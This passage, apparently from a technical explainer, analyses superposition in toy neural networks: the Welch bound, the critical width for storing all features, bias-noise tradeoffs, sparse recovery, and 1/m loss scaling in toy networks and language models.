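Suppose all n feature vectors have length 1. The matrix of their inner products has ones on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of the squares of all its entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal ones and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives the Welch bound on the mean squared overlap:

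average of g_ij² ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, the right-hand side is close to 1/m. Equality holds exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. For rare features the noise variance is therefore at least about Ē/(3m).

The bound is easy to approach. Random unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the best possible arrangement has only 10% less noise than a random one. Many arrangements also reach the bound exactly. Cowsik and colleagues constructed one from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows, by choosing m of its columns as the hidden dimensions. Its inner products form a regular pattern that trained weights don't show. With the length and bias tuned numerically, the constructed network had essentially the same loss as trained networks over the whole range of widths.

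### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues asked whether a network in this regime stores all its features. Their main example has 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, of which 50 are active on average, so p = 0.005. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2, which makes every loss four times as large as it would be with values between 0 and 1. They started each network from random unit vectors and trained it for 30,000 steps, drawing new inputs at each step.

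In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of length of order 1 and the other with vectors near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the features. The biases split in the same way. As m grew, features moved from the second group to the first until the second was empty. Guo and colleagues call the width at which this happens the critical width m*. In their networks with Ē = 50, every feature was in the first group by m = 350, where each dimension holds about 29 features, compared with two for antipodal pairs.

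To count the stored features they used

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

which equals k if k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. The fraction r/n rises continuously to 1, so they describe the change as a continuous phase transition. Below m* the loss falls slowly with width, and above it the loss falls roughly as 1/m. Ten runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical results, unlike the small networks, where runs often ended in different shapes.

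Identical features end up in two groups because each stored feature adds noise to all the others. If r features are stored, the noise variance is proportional to r/m, and so is the loss of each stored feature. The total loss from stored features then grows as r²/m, whereas each dropped feature adds a fixed amount. Storing one more feature has two costs of equal size, its own error and the extra noise at the other outputs. The network therefore stops adding features when the error of each stored feature is half the loss from dropping one. In the limit where 1 ≪ Ē ≪ m ≪ n, this gives

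m* = 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²) · Ē log(n/Ē)

where v̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of an active value. The prefactor is 1 for values uniform between 0 and 2, so the formula gives m* ≈ 265 for the main example.

The formula's dependence on Ē and n is more reliable than its prefactor. When Guo and colleagues varied Ē and divided each width by Ē log(n/Ē), the transition points fell close together. But the formula implies that m* should increase when active values vary more, and in the trained networks it decreased. Minimising the loss of the normal-noise model numerically, without taking the limit, gives the correct trend. The formula also predicts a constant number of features per dimension below m*, while the trained networks packed features more densely as their width approached m*.

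### Why the loss grows almost as p²

Above the critical width, the loss per feature follows the formula given earlier for networks that store every feature:

L ≈ 2σ² Ē² log(n/Ē) / (mn)

With n and m fixed, this loss grows as p² log(1/p), while the pair energy gives a loss proportional to p. The negative bias accounts for the difference.

Suppose first that the bias only cancels the average disturbance and that all vectors have length 1. If the overlaps have mixed signs, the loss is still the sum over pairs, as noted earlier. This loss is about τ²/2 per feature, so it is proportional to p.

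Now lower the bias by a further βτ, which is β standard deviations of the noise. An inactive output is then wrong only when the noise exceeds βτ, and the probability of this falls very quickly as β grows. The bias also distorts the active outputs, and lengthening the vectors corrects only part of the distortion. For uniform values starting at zero and small noise, the loss per feature is

L ≈ τ² [K(β) + p(1 + β²/4)]

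where K(β) is the average of max(z − β, 0)² for a standard normal variable z. Inside the second bracket, 1 is the error from the noise itself, and β²/4 is the distortion that remains after lengthening. The best β balances K against a term with a factor of p, so rarer features have a larger β.

The table applies this to two values of p with the same n and m. Losses are in units of the noise variance at p = 0.0005.

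| Activation probability | Noise variance | Loss with no extra bias | Best β | Loss with best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.0018 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.139 |

Making the features ten times more common multiplies the loss by 10 without the extra bias and by about 76 with it. With the best β, nearly 90% of the loss comes from active outputs. Only a fraction p of outputs is active, and the noise variance on each is also proportional to p, which gives the formula its factor of p². For very small p, the best β approaches √(2 log(1/p)), which produces the logarithm in the formula.

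No other activation function could avoid the p². Cowsik and colleagues prove that any function applied to each output separately leaves an error on active features of at least a constant times τ², even when the active features are known, because a single output is not enough to separate a feature's exact value from the noise. The ReLU is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best such decoder. Decoders that use all outputs together can do better. Compressed sensing, for example, can recover sparse inputs exactly by searching for the sparsest set of features that explains the hidden layer.

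The two regimes meet where about one feature is active. If no overlap exceeds roughly 1/√m, a bias of −1/√m removes the interference from any single active feature and adds an error of about 1/(4m) to that feature's output. The loss per feature is then about p/(4m), which grows linearly in p, as the pair energy does. When Ē features are active, their combined interference is about √Ē times larger. The bias has to grow with it, which multiplies the squared error on each active feature by about Ē, ignoring logarithmic factors.

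### Recovering the set of active features

A network can have a low loss without identifying which features are active. In the table's second row, the noise exceeds the bias at about 0.9% of inactive outputs. With 10,000 features, that is about 89 false signals per input, compared with 50 active features. The false signals are small, so they add little to the squared error.

For their on-or-off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues also study exact recovery of the active set when each feature is active independently with probability p. For unit vectors that form a tight frame, the bias −½ (adjusted for the average disturbance) leaves output i with

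(x_i − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} g_ij (x_j − p)

The sign is right whenever the sum is smaller than ½ in absolute value. The variance of the sum is at most pn/m = Ē/m, and Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to be from its mean, bounds the probability that the sum reaches ½ in absolute value. Summing this bound over all n outputs gives the theorem. The network recovers the active set with high probability if the largest overlap is much smaller than 1/log n and Ē is well below m/log n.

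The explicit constants make the condition strict. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, it allows at most 3.6 active features on average, even if every overlap is as small as the Welch bound permits. The normal approximation suggests about 12 for the same vectors. In Guo and colleagues' example, a network of this width stores all its features with 50 active. Squared error can stay low despite many small false signals that would prevent exact recovery.

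Their earlier condition, for recovering every possible set of k active features, is harder to meet. For equiangular tight frames (tight frames whose overlaps all have the same size), Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the exact limit on k when n > m + 1, which is about √m/2 if n is much larger than m. For example, taking one unit vector on each of the 276 equiangular lines in 23 dimensions gives a frame that allows recovery of any two active features but not every set of three. For random normal vectors, the limit also grows as √m, up to a logarithmic factor. Independent features almost never form the least favourable sets, so far more features can be active in the average case once m is large.

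The term k log n also appears when a network computes with the stored features. Li and colleagues study a layer that reads a random hidden vector and outputs the logical AND of every pair of features. When k is tiny compared with n, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k log n, depending on whether the layer uses the best bias and whether the limit is on the expected number of errors or on the chance of any error. Errors cluster because an unusually large disturbance to one feature affects every pair containing it. A layer can therefore be free of errors on almost all inputs while its expected number of errors is still large.

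### One over the width, in toy networks and language models

In both regimes, the loss falls as 1/m once all features are stored. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found this in toy networks with one active feature on average. They controlled superposition directly through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors and makes the network drop rare features, while a reversed version pulls every vector towards length 1 and makes the network store all features.

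In the first case, the loss was the total frequency of the dropped features, so how it changed with width depended on the frequency distribution. In the second, the loss fell as a power of the width m, with an exponent near 1. With 10,240 features and widths up to 1,024, the exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three differently shaped frequency distributions. The loss fell more steeply with width when the frequencies were very uneven.

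Their explanation starts from inputs with a single active feature, so it concerns the pair energy. They note that for a bias to cancel interference well, a small largest overlap matters more than a small sum of squared overlaps, which agrees with the energy's cutoff. About m²/2 vectors, those of the more frequent features, had length above 1. This number is close to the maximum size of an equiangular tight frame. Unless the frequencies were very uneven, the squared overlaps of these vectors also varied less than those of random vectors. When the researchers raised the average number of active features from 1 to about 7.5, the loss grew roughly in proportion. This matches the linear growth of the pair energy, although 7.5 is well above the range where one would expect that growth to hold, and the features in this test had unequal frequencies.

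They then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. Its vector is the corresponding row of the output matrix, which turns the last hidden layer into a score for every possible next token. These models have more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues reported three measurements:

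- No row had a length near zero, so the models represent all their tokens in superposition.
- The mean squared overlap between normalised rows fell roughly as 1/m, with enough scatter that they did not fit a line.
- The models' prediction loss on four text collections fitted C/m^a plus a constant, with a = 0.91 ± 0.04.

The second measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. Random vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and the Welch bound prevents the mean from falling much below that. The result rules out heavy clustering, but it doesn't show whether the vectors repel each other or point in random directions. The spread of the squared overlaps, which was unusually small in the toy networks, would be a better test.

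The fitted exponent also includes effects other than width, because wider language models are deeper and have more parameters. The fit used a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss, but argue that width would matter either way because designers balance the two. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They think the evidence supports one interpretation of the output matrix but does not identify why loss falls with size. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

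Language models also use a different loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct token. Liu and colleagues expand it for small overlaps and find one term proportional to the squared overlaps, which gives the 1/m scaling, and another proportional to the overlaps themselves. If both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", training pulls their vectors together, an attraction that the toy model with independent features lacks.

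Guo and colleagues cite experiments on the critical width by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. The loss levelled off at a floor in networks narrower than a critical width that scales as Ē log(n/Ē), which fits the idea that narrow networks drop features.

### What remains of the repelling particles

The vectors still spread out. Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all vectors must have the same length but can point anywhere. Its mean squared overlap reached the Welch bound, and its average overlap reached the minimum of −1/(n − 1), so the vectors add up to zero. When frequencies differ, a more frequent feature takes up a larger share of the dimensions and receives less noise, just as the common feature in the five-feature experiment pushed its neighbours away.

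Because the force is one-sided, the noise in trained networks is not quite normal at larger m/n. Its positive tail is thinner, which implies that the largest overlaps are more often negative than positive. This reduces the signals that leak past the bias and explains most of the small amount by which the loss of trained networks falls below the prediction. The effect vanishes as m/n goes to zero.

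But spreading the vectors out matters much less here than it did for six features in a plane. In a second variant, Guo and colleagues froze the vectors in random directions and trained only a common length and a common bias. The loss depended on width in the same overall way as in the fully trained networks. Any tight frame with small overlaps has nearly the same loss in this regime, so a triangle, a pentagon or an antiprism has no particular advantage.

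The loss is no longer a sum over pairs either. The noise variance is such a sum, but the loss depends on it in a strongly nonlinear way. Suppose the bias sits 2.4 standard deviations of the noise below zero, as in the example with p = 0.005, and all squared overlaps double while the bias stays fixed. Under the normal approximation, the loss on inactive outputs increases sixteenfold, rather than doubling as a sum over pairs would, because the noise overcomes the bias much more often.

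No single energy works for every p, either. For five very rare features in a plane, the best bias is −0.28 at any p, but in a crowded network it grows roughly as √p. The number of stored features also changes, since m* is nearly proportional to p. A network of fixed width that stores all its features when they are rare will drop some when they become common enough.
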